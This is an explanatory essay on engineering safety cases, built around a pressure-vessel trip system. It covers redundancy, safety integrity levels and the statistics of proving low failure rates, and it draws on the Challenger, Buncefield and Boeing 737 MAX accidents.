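# Fewer safety-relevant subsystems: what it costs to prove a system safe, and what redundancy and kill switches can and cannot prove

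## What a safety argument has to show

A safety argument, or safety case, is a structured claim that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions of use, together with the evidence for that claim. Firms that run railways, nuclear plants, oil depots and military equipment write them, usually for a regulator or customer who decides whether the system may go into service. Under the definition in the British Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, the case must be compelling, comprehensible and valid "for a given application in a given operating environment". The definition is limited in this way because nobody can show that a machine is safe for every use in every place.

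Every part that safety depends on needs evidence, which takes time and money to gather. Engineers therefore try to limit the number of such parts, and they often hope to make a weak part acceptable by adding a spare or a way to stop the whole system. By the end, a reader should be able to judge whether the evidence supports a claim that a system fails dangerously less than once in a given number of years, and how much a spare or an emergency stop adds. The same questions apply to AI systems and their proposed kill switches.

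### A pressure vessel and its trip system

Suppose a steel vessel in a chemical plant holds gas under pressure. A control system keeps the pressure in its normal range by opening and closing an inlet valve. About once in ten years, it loses control and the pressure climbs. A trip system, with its own sensor and logic, then has to detect this and open a vent valve to let the gas out. The plant has to meet one requirement, which is that the vessel ruptures at most once in 100,000 years.

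The control system runs the process continuously, and when it fails somebody usually notices soon because the pressure drifts. The trip is a protection system, which acts when control fails. It may do nothing for years and then have to work immediately. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, separate failures that built-in diagnostics reveal from failures that only a test or a real demand reveals. For example, a vent valve that has rusted shut can go undiscovered until the pressure rises and the valve has to open.

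The hazard in this plant is pressure higher than the vessel can withstand. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. If the vessel bursts in an empty yard, the owner loses only the vessel, but if a maintenance crew is working beside it, people die.

A safe state is a condition, reachable in time, in which the hazard cannot cause harm. For the vessel, it is an open vent and low pressure. Leveson (2006), in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, gives older examples: a railway semaphore signal moves to "stop" if its cable breaks, and air brakes come on if the line leaks, because air pressure holds them off. Neither needs power to become safe. The vent valve can work the same way if a spring opens it and compressed air holds it shut. A process that needs emergency cooling does need power, because its pumps must keep running through the emergency.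 HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the British workplace safety regulator, treats the power supply of such a process as part of the protection system.

The trip's sensor, logic and vent valve together form a channel, which is a complete path from sensor to action that can perform a safety function alone. Wiring a second sensor to the same valve does not create a second channel, because if the valve sticks, neither sensor can open it.

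Each of these parts is a safety-relevant subsystem, meaning a part whose failure or wrong behaviour can cause a hazard or disable the protection against one. Closer inspection tends to add to the list. If the safety function depends on an operator hearing an alarm and pressing a button, the operator is on the list too, and HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system the operator fails to take the right action about one time in ten. Parts with no obvious connection to safety can also belong on the list. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a car whose air bags deployed if the driver had the radio on and pressed the brake while a rear window was moving. Simulation tools caught the fault in the electronic design, and no cars had to be recalled.

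The vessel's control system belongs on the list too, because its failure causes the excess pressure, but the claim made for it is modest and needs little evidence. If a control system wasn't built to a safety standard, HSE doesn't allow a claimed failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is about one failure in eleven years of continuous running. The vessel's figure of one failure in ten years is just within that limit. Anyone who wants to claim a rate below the limit has to build and prove the control system as a safety system.

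### Two ways to fail, and a way to do harm without failing

The vent valve may corrode and stick. This is a random failure, caused by wear, breakage or disturbance, and an engineer with records of many similar valves can estimate how often to expect it. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or software. For example, someone may specify a set point for the trip that is above the pressure the vessel can bear. Every copy of the trip then contains the same mistake, so replacing one with another of the same model doesn't fix it.

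IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or similar factors can remove. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, finds the standard's definitions of systematic and random failure puzzling. The standard ties random failure to hardware degradation, but a few stray photons can flip a bit in a memory chip. Counting such flips as random seems most sensible, since a manufacturer can observe many chips and state how often flips occur.

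Mistakes in a specification are common, but no comparable rate exists for them. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analyses 34 incidents involving control systems. According to the summary in FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% of them, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in another 15%, and installation and commissioning in the rest. The collection is small and the analysis dates from 1995, so these shares may not hold for a new plant. Even so, specification mistakes were the largest group, and adding spare hardware does not correct them.

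Reliability and safety are different properties. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) defines a part as reliable if it performs a required function under specified conditions for a given time without failing. Safety concerns the harm that a system may do to its surroundings, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use the word in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. A pressure trip set too high may open at exactly the specified pressure every time, which makes it perfectly reliable, but the vessel bursts before the trip opens. A trip that vents gas at every small change in the gauge reading is unreliable, but it keeps the vessel from bursting. Leveson's extreme case is the nuclear weapon, whose safety depends on its not working. Accidents can also happen without any part failing, and these can be the hardest to foresee.

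### "It has never failed"

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986 and its crew died. The shuttle fleet had flown 24 times before without losing a vehicle. The physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the risk within NASA in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

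Twenty-four safe flights were not enough to show which group was right. If the true risk of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, all 24 would still be safe almost four times out of five.

Officials counted several shuttle flights as successes even though hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the solid rocket boosters. The rings were not designed to erode, so the erosion was a warning. Officials instead reasoned that they had a safety factor of three, because the erosion had gone only a third of a radius deep and a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor left, even though it is still standing.

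Any evidence from the 24 earlier flights also came from launches with warmer booster joints. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the joints were at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C) on the coldest of those launches and 31 (about −1 °C) on Challenger's last.

### "It has a backup"

Each of those booster joints had a second O-ring behind the first, to seal the joint if the first failed. NASA at first listed the joint as redundant, meaning it had more seals than it needed. But tests showed that the joint bends open as the motor fires. In 1982 managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster programme, accepted that the second ring stopped sealing once the pressure reached about 40% of its expected maximum. That December Marshall stopped listing the joint as redundant.

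People continued to rely on the second ring. Several managers told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that they had expected it to work except when the dimensions of the parts combined in the worst way, and documents at NASA and its contractor carried the old label long after the change. The Commission's chairman asked Glynn Lunney, a former manager of the shuttle programme, whether experience had shown the joint to be redundant after all, and Lunney said he knew of no such experience.

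Tank 912 at Buncefield, an oil depot in Hertfordshire, is closer to the pressure vessel. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the disaster, describes the tank's two layers of protection. A gauge displayed the fuel level in the control room and could sound three alarms. An independent switch, set above those alarm levels, was meant to close the pipeline valves automatically. At 3.05 on the morning of 11 December 2005 the gauge stuck while petrol kept flowing in, so none of its alarms sounded. The switch did not act either. By 5.37 the tank was overflowing, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded shortly after six. Over 40 people were hurt. Nobody died, and the industrial estate next door was fairly quiet so early on a Sunday.

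The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the supplier had not explained this to the installers, who seem to have taken the padlock for a guard against tampering and left it off. The gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. The faults in each device made the site depend more on the other, but management never examined the two together. The control room screen also showed a red emergency "stop" button for the tank valves, but nobody had ever fitted the function behind it, and some of the supervisors did not know that.

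A backup strengthens a safety argument if someone has shown that it works and that it will still work in the conditions where the first system fails. At Buncefield, a second switch from the same supplier, fitted by the same installers, would probably have lacked its padlock too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### Claim, conditions, evidence, reasoning

The safety consultancy Adelard builds a safety case from claims, evidence and an argument that links them. The conditions of use should be a separate element, because a claim can be true in one setting and false in another. The National Research Council gives the example of guidance software that was dependable in the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where the assumptions built into it about its surroundings no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically.

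The claim for the vessel is that it ruptures at most once in 100,000 years. This claim is about the vessel, not the quality of the trip, and evidence could contradict the number.

The conditions of use include the gas the plant handles and the fastest rate at which the inlet can admit it, since the designers sized the vent for these. They also include what people do, for example that technicians test the vent valve at stated intervals and that nobody raises the set point to avoid interruptions. If the owner later doubles the flow, the old argument no longer covers the plant.

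The evidence would consist of records of how often control systems of this type fail to control the pressure, results of tests on the valve, a calculation showing that the vent releases gas faster than the inlet supplies it, and a check of the set point against the strength of the steel. A statement that all this is in order is not enough. The operator at Buncefield had told regulators in a safety report that the site complied with industry codes. The codes required fire-resistant joints in the walls meant to contain spilled fuel. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, a review of the detailed design would have shown that the joints did not meet this requirement. Many of them leaked in the fire.

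The vessel ruptures from excess pressure only if the control system fails to control the pressure and the trip fails on the same occasion, so two fairly ordinary systems might together achieve a very low rate of rupture. This reasoning is sound only if nothing disables both at once, such as a shared power supply or a technician who sets both sensors wrongly. It also depends on someone having found all the hazards. For example, the vessel might rupture at normal pressure because its wall has corroded, and the trip would not prevent that.

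Bloomfield and Rushby think experience in aviation suggests that the weak part of the work is making sure the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. By their account, accidents to modern aircraft have come from gaps in those requirements, and none has come from a failure to check that the system met them. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. A reviewer with limited time should probably spend more of it on the list of hazards than on the test results.

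The vessel's argument still lacks the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the trip does not work when the pressure rises. The ten years and the 100,000 determine the largest PFD that the rule permits.

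## Setting the target failure rate and the assumed conditions of use

An engineer works backwards from the vessel's limit of one rupture in 100,000 years to a requirement for the trip. In *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, Ladkin (2011) calls this approach novel for the late 1990s, when IEC 61508 appeared. Until then, engineers had mostly tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong, a task with no natural end. Under the standard, they put a number on the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable.

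### From a tolerable accident rate to a requirement

Someone must first decide how often an accident is tolerable, and no calculation can settle that. It helps to restate the rate for the people it affects. At one rupture per 100,000 vessel-years, an owner who runs one vessel for 30 years accepts a chance of about 1 in 3,300 that it ruptures, while a company with 200 such vessels should expect a rupture somewhere every 500 years. The tolerable rate also depends on what the system replaces and what else it is for. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that human surgeons make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot would reduce the risk in many cases. Military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because their users also need protection from the enemy.

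The vessel's requirement sets a limit on ruptures, but other requirements set a limit on deaths. If a crew works beside the vessel a tenth of the time, dividing the rupture rate by ten can underestimate the death rate, because crews often come when something is wrong with the vessel, which is also when it is most likely to burst. Anyone who relies on the yard usually being empty to meet a limit on deaths therefore needs to know when people go there.

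Next comes the demand rate, which is how often the trip has to act. The vessel's one loss of control in ten years makes 0.1 demands a year. Anything else that raises the pressure, such as a blocked outlet or a fire under the vessel, adds to this. Dividing the tolerable rate by the demand rate gives the largest PFD that the trip may have:

0.00001 ruptures a year ÷ 0.1 demands a year = 0.0001

The trip may therefore fail on at most 1 demand in 10,000. An error in the demand rate changes the rupture rate as much as a proportional error in the PFD. If the control system loses control every two years, a trip that just meets its requirement still lets the vessel rupture once in 20,000 years. The calculation also assigns the whole allowed rupture rate to excess pressure. An owner who reserves half of it for a corroded wall needs a trip with a PFD of 1 in 20,000.

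A requirement also has to state what the trip does. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* separates the requirement for a safety function from the requirement for its integrity, the probability that it performs satisfactorily. For the vessel, the function is to open the vent before the pressure exceeds what the steel can withstand, and the 1 in 10,000 is the integrity requirement.

The engineer then divides the 1 in 10,000 among the parts of the channel. The trip fails if the sensor, the logic or the vent valve fails, and for probabilities this small the total is very nearly the sum of the three. The engineer might allocate 0.00003 to the sensor, 0.00002 to the logic and 0.00005 to the valve, which gets the largest share because it moves and can stick.

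An allocation soon shows whether the plan is realistic. Suppose technicians test the valve once a year and it can stick at any time in between. If it sticks, it stays stuck for half a year on average before a test finds it. A PFD of 0.00005 then allows it to stick only once in 10,000 years. Hardly any maker could support that claim for a single valve, so the owner will probably have to test more often, fit a second valve or make demands less frequent.

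### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 has four bands of required failure probability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The level depends on the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for a function that acts on demand, and on the hourly rate of dangerous failures for one that works continuously. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists the upper limit for each level. The last column converts the hourly limit into years of continuous running.

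| Level | On demand: probability of failure below | Continuous: failures per hour below | Hourly limit as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 110 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 years |

The lower limit of each band is the upper limit of the next, and SIL 4 ends at 1 in 100,000 demands or 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. The two scales agree for a function that must act about once a year. If it fails on one demand in ten, it fails about once in ten years, or roughly 10⁻⁵ times an hour.

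The trip's target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. A buyer who specifies only SIL 3 may get a trip that fails on almost 1 demand in 1,000. The vessel could then rupture about once in 10,000 years, ten times as often as the requirement allows. The order should state the target failure rate as well as the SIL.

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, including its hardware and software. Ladkin notes that the numbers in the standard concern random failures, and that the standard sets no explicit numerical requirement for software, whose failures count as systematic. Developers instead follow the methods that the standard recommends for each level. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find this odd because a function cannot meet its numerical target unless its software does too, so the software has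 a numerical requirement even if nobody writes it down. They know of very few cases in which a developer has adequately demonstrated to an assessor that software met such a requirement.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation, which IEC 61508 does not cover, bases the permitted probability of a failure on how severe its effects would be. For the most severe class, Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ "catastrophic failure conditions" per hour, or one in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby express the same idea without a number, describing such a failure as "not anticipated to occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type". They also cite a rule that no single fault may cause such a failure.

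A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far longer than the 30 years an aircraft flies, but a fleet accumulates hours much faster than a single aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that with 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, the probability of at least one such failure is about 0.1. This figure is consistent with each aircraft flying about 3,300 hours a year, or 100 million hours in all for the fleet. It covers only one critical system, and an aircraft has many. If each aircraft had 100 that just met the requirement, we would expect about ten catastrophic failures across the fleet. Littlewood and Strigini therefore do not think the requirement unreasonable.

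The billion-hour figure usually excludes software faults, as it did when Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993. A programming mistake causes a failure only when a particular combination of events occurs, and nobody can work out from the design how likely that is. Littlewood and Strigini accept this difficulty, and doubt that anyone could show by testing that complex software meets such a low failure rate. They still consider it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk. An aircraft can meet the target on paper but fail more often in service because the calculation leaves out software faults.

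Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a failure rate per flight may be more sensible for flight controls than a rate per hour, because safety-related failures are most likely at take-off and landing. An aircraft on one-hour flights takes off and lands ten times as often per hour flown as an identical aircraft on ten-hour flights, so the two can have different failure rates per hour.

### Building a usage profile

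A failure rate has no meaning without a statement of how the system will be used. A usage profile is the assumed mix and frequency of situations in which a system will operate. To build one for the vessel, an engineer first lists the plant's operations over a year: steady running, start-up, changes of feed gas, cleaning, and shutdown for repair. Plant logs show how often each occurs and how long it lasts. Hours alone are not enough, since start-ups may take 100 hours a year and still produce a third of the demands on the trip, because operators are moving valves by hand and the pressure is changing.

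The profile also has to describe the surroundings, such as the temperature range, dirt in the gas, vibration and electrical interference. The designers may not know which of these matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS (the satellite positioning system) or need location data. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

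People's behavior is the hardest condition of use to describe. Procedures specify how often technicians should test the valve and how operators should respond to an alarm, but reading maintenance records and observing a few night shifts in the control room will give a better idea of what they actually do. For a new plant, the engineer has to use records from similar plants, note the differences, and compare the profile with the logs once the plant is running.

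The profile then supplies the weights for calculating the PFD. When demands are sorted into classes, each class has a share p of all demands and a chance f that the system fails on a demand of that class. The PFD is the sum of p × f over all the classes.

Suppose the trip's program averages the last five seconds of pressure readings so that electrical noise does not set it off. When the pressure rises slowly, the program always opens the vent in time. When a compressor upstream surges, the pressure reaches the limit of what the steel can withstand in three seconds, and the program always acts too late. Plant A has a new compressor that hardly ever surges, while Plant B has an old one. Both plants use the same program and have 0.1 demands a year.

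| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demands that are slow rises | 99.999% | 99% |
| Share of demands that are surges | 0.001% | 1% |
| PFD of the program | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| PFD of the trip, with 0.00008 for sensor and valve | 0.00009 | 0.01008 |
| One rupture in about | 110,000 years | 1,000 years |

The program stays within the 0.00002 allocated to the logic at plant A but exceeds it by a factor of 500 at plant B, even though the code is the same.

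Converting from A to B is easy in this example because we know which demands make the program fail. In practice nobody knows this in advance, or they would correct the program. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

Even a very small difference between profiles can matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe critical software that stops performing its critical function when a certain combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's operating records usually contain no examples of this mode, because it seems irrelevant to normal use. If the combination occasionally occurs in a customer's plant, the software will occasionally fail there, however good its record. They therefore insist that the inputs in the new use must follow the same distribution as those in the records, and that "very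 similar" is not enough.

### Exposure in car safety

Car makers cannot choose who drives their cars or on which roads, so ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, includes the conditions of use in its classification of hazards. Engineers score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4, for how much of the time a car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and controllability (1 to 3, for how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm). A total of 10 gives level D, the most demanding, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

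Suppose a fault can make a car run off the road, but only on ice. The injuries could be fatal and few drivers could prevent the crash, so severity and controllability both score 3. Where icy roads make up less than 1% of driving time, exposure scores 2 and the fault is rated level B. In a northern region where they make up more than 10%, exposure scores 4 and the same fault in the same car is rated level D.

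An assessor should ask whose driving the exposure figures describe and whether the maker will sell the car anywhere else. The assessor should also check how finely the engineers have divided the situations. Ice on a bend at night takes up less driving time than ice in general, so a team can lower any exposure score by defining situations narrowly enough. The percentages mean little if the fault and the situation have a common cause. If cold weather makes a sensor fail, the car is likely to be on ice when it fails, even if ice is rare over the year.

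To judge controllability, the assessor should ask whether the trials used ordinary drivers who had no advance warning and faced every alarm the fault would set off. Designers can also restrict how a vehicle is used instead of estimating how it will be used. Bloomfield and Rushby mention operational design domains (the conditions a vehicle is designed to drive in) and separate guards that keep a system within such limits.

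### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's classification of one function in the 737 MAX depended on an assumption about controllability by pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep angles to the oncoming air these engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the first crash, one purpose of MCAS was to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training.

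Boeing had to classify how severe the effects would be if MCAS acted when it should not. For normal flight it chose "major", which covers reduced control or more work for the crew and ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". KNKT gives the permitted probability as 1 in 100,000 for a major failure condition and 1 in 10 million for a hazardous one. Only the two worse classes required a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a failure to the combinations of causes behind it, and Boeing did not draw one for unwanted MCAS action.

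The classification depended on assumptions about what the pilots would do. Following guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that they would respond within three seconds. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists further assumptions. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the force on the control column by trimming, which means adjusting the stabiliser with electric switches on the control wheel, and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. One of these procedures used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, though Boeing considered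 the switches available but not required.

Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not experience the fault's other effects, such as a control column that shakes to warn of a stall and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crews in both accidents faced these at the same time. Engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations, and judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed that pilots would use trim to counter each one.

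MCAS also became stronger during development. At first it could move the stabiliser by 0.6°, but low-speed flight tests showed that this was too little, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5°. Since the stabiliser could move only 4.2° in the nose-down direction, two uncorrected activations could move it to its limit. The NTSB records that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in the simulator after this change and that its classification stayed the same. KNKT, however, found that Boeing had simulated unwanted activation only up to 0.6°. Boeing also did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's specialists may not have known about the larger movement.

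The aircraft had a wing-angle sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. KNKT explains that Boeing could have considered using both, but that the rules did not require it for a function classed as major. KNKT also compared the sensor's failure rate with the targets. About 250 MAX aircraft, each with two sensors, had flown some 500,000 hours in total, and one sensor had failed, a rate of one failure per million sensor hours. That rate meets the target for a major condition but is ten times the limit for a hazardous one.

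An estimate from a single failure is very rough. The wider 737 fleet had 25 false stall warnings in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours, mostly because these sensors failed. Even at this lower rate, a single sensor would barely have met the limit for a hazardous condition and would have missed the billion-hour target by a factor of 100.

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX left Denpasar with a replacement sensor that read 21° too high. MCAS pushed the nose down 12 times, and the crew took about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out that they should use the cutout switches. They then trimmed the aircraft with a hand-turned wheel and landed safely in Jakarta. Another crew flew the same aircraft the next morning. The captain repeatedly countered MCAS with the electric trim, then gave control to the first officer, who did not trim enough. Neither pilot used the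 cutout switches, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. The manuals and training had not mentioned MCAS.

In November the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. If a faulty sensor made the stabiliser push the nose down, pilots were to use the cutout switches and leave them in that position for the rest of the flight.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did use the cutout switches, on 10 March 2019. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the official Ethiopian account, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. Just after take-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to 74.5°, while the right one showed about 15°. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The captain trimmed against it, but the stabiliser ended at 2.3 units, compared with 5.6 at take-off (lower numbers push the nose further down). At about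 05:40:38 the first officer suggested using the cutout switches and the captain agreed. Five seconds later MCAS commanded another nose-down movement, but the stabiliser did not move, so the switches had worked as designed.

They had also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim while the stabiliser was still in a position that pushed the nose down. The crew pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms) to keep the aircraft climbing. The engines stayed near take-off power, and the speed passed the permitted maximum of 340 knots. The first officer tried to trim manually and reported within seconds that it was not working. This was probably because air loads on a badly trimmed tail grow with speed and can make the trim wheel too heavy to turn.

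After about two and a half minutes the crew restored the switches to their normal position. The recorder did not register the switches directly, so EAIB infers this from two brief electric trim inputs, which were too short to raise the stabiliser much. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. The nose dropped, and the recordings stopped 23 seconds after that activation began. All 157 people on board died. The cutout switches could stop the stabiliser from moving further out of trim, but the crew needed to bring it back towards neutral before using them, because at that speed they had no easy way to do so afterwards.

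American and Ethiopian investigators disagree about parts of this account. The NTSB later said that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and that EAIB had left out the evidence for this. It also called EAIB's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had informed all MAX operators four months before the crash. The dispute about the bird matters little when judging the choice of a single sensor, because any aircraft's usage profile should include birds near a runway, and one of them could disable the only sensor MCAS was using.

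The NTSB recommended that manufacturers reconsider every safety assessment that assumes pilots will respond immediately and correctly to a fault, and that they account for all the alerts that could accompany the fault. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking such assumptions. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had already found that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design.

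## Showing by test, field record or proof that the target is met

The trip on the pressure vessel may fail on at most 1 demand in 10,000, and the usage profile describes those demands. The owner needs evidence that the trip meets this target, and the most direct way to get it is to trigger the trip many times and count the failures.

### The length of a failure-free test

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, whatever happened in the hours before. Its chance of running for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). Engineers who want confidence C that the rate is below λ make the test so long that a system with exactly this rate would get through it with a chance of only 1 − C:

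e^(−λT) = 1 − C, so T = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ

If a protection system fails on a share p of its demands, its chance of handling n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Showing with confidence C that the share is no higher than p therefore takes n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p) demands without a failure. For small p, this is very nearly −ln(1 − C) ÷ p, where the numerator is about 3.0 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

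| Claim | Failure-free test for 95% confidence | Failure-free test for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| PFD below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| PFD below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| Rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour | 34 years | 53 years |
| Rate below 10⁻⁸ an hour | 34,000 years | 53,000 years |
| Rate below 10⁻⁹ an hour | 340,000 years | 530,000 years |

The trip therefore needs about 46,000 demands without a failure for 99% confidence. This means that a trip with a PFD of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass the test at most one time in a hundred. The 99% is not the probability that this particular trip meets the target, which also depends on what the engineers knew about the trip beforehand.

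At 0.1 demands a year, the plant would take 460,000 years to produce 46,000 demands. A test bench that feeds simulated pressure readings to the trip's program could run them in 32 days if each took a minute. Showing that the program meets its own allocation of 0.00002 takes 230,000 demands, or 160 days on one bench and 16 days on ten. Opening the vent valve 46,000 times would wear it out, and would reveal little about a valve that sits still for years and then has to move. The evidence for its share of the PFD has to come from records of many similar valves.

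If the program fails once and nobody changes it, the engineers can still reach 99% confidence with about 66,000 demands and only that one failure. If they correct the program, the old test results don't automatically apply to the new version, because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a bad correction can make software worse by any amount.

Annex D of IEC 61508-7, which gives guidance on software that already has a history of use, includes a similar table. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces it, and it requires 460,000 failure-free demands for 99% confidence in a function at SIL 4. This is ten times Ladkin and Littlewood's figure because Annex D uses the strict end of the SIL 4 band, one failure in 100,000 demands, while they use the lenient end, one in 10,000.

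### What a failure-free run predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also ask how likely a system is to survive another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure. They start with an observer who has no idea of the failure rate and treats all values of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ failure-free hours, high rates have become implausible, and the weight on each λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the survival chance e^(−λt) with these weights gives

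R(t) = t₀ ÷ (t + t₀)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Its chance of running for another 10,000 is 1 in 11, and for another million about 1 in 1,000. A system has an even chance of running for another billion hours without failing only after it has already run for a billion without failing.

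Littlewood and Strigini concede that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a system was built. They therefore work out what an observer would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test to conclude afterwards that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer already puts the chance at 46% before the test. The test adds only four percentage points, and the observer has to justify the initial 46% in some other way.

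### Finding faults and removing them

Most programs fail during development, and their developers correct them. Reliability growth models use the times between failures to estimate how reliable a program has become. Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to failures from tests of a command and control system during its development. The times below are in units of execution time.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean time |
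|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini consistently saw the same diminishing returns in their other work. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so developers remove them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing one improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

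*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, extrapolates the fall in a program's failure rate as developers remove faults. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its developers removed the first fault, and on fewer than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults before the program was reliable enough for flight control. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing. The estimates for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All six estimates assume that a trend fitted to a few faults continues far beyond the data.

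### One failure in a billion flights

Butler and Finelli also calculated how long it would take to measure such a failure rate directly. If a system has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a 10-hour mission, its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so a tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the average wait would still be 114 years. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, and that one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

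Systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can be run quickly in tests are an exception. The expected test time is R × K × t ÷ P, where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour in service, t is the length of the mission and P is the permitted probability of failure. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing to the one-in-a-billion target takes 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 32 years at one input an hour and 16 days at one a month. Butler and Finelli warn that these figures are optimistic, because systems that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one and because testers have to check every answer.

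This exception doesn't help flight control software, which reads its sensors many times a second at a rate nobody can slow down. It applies to protection systems like the vessel's trip, because real demands are years apart and a test bench can produce one a minute. Such a system also has a far less demanding target than flight control software.

### Field history

A supplier may offer a service record in place of a test. Engineers call software accepted on such a record "proven in use". The formulas are the same as for a test, but someone other than the engineers chose the inputs and watched for failures, usually for another purpose.

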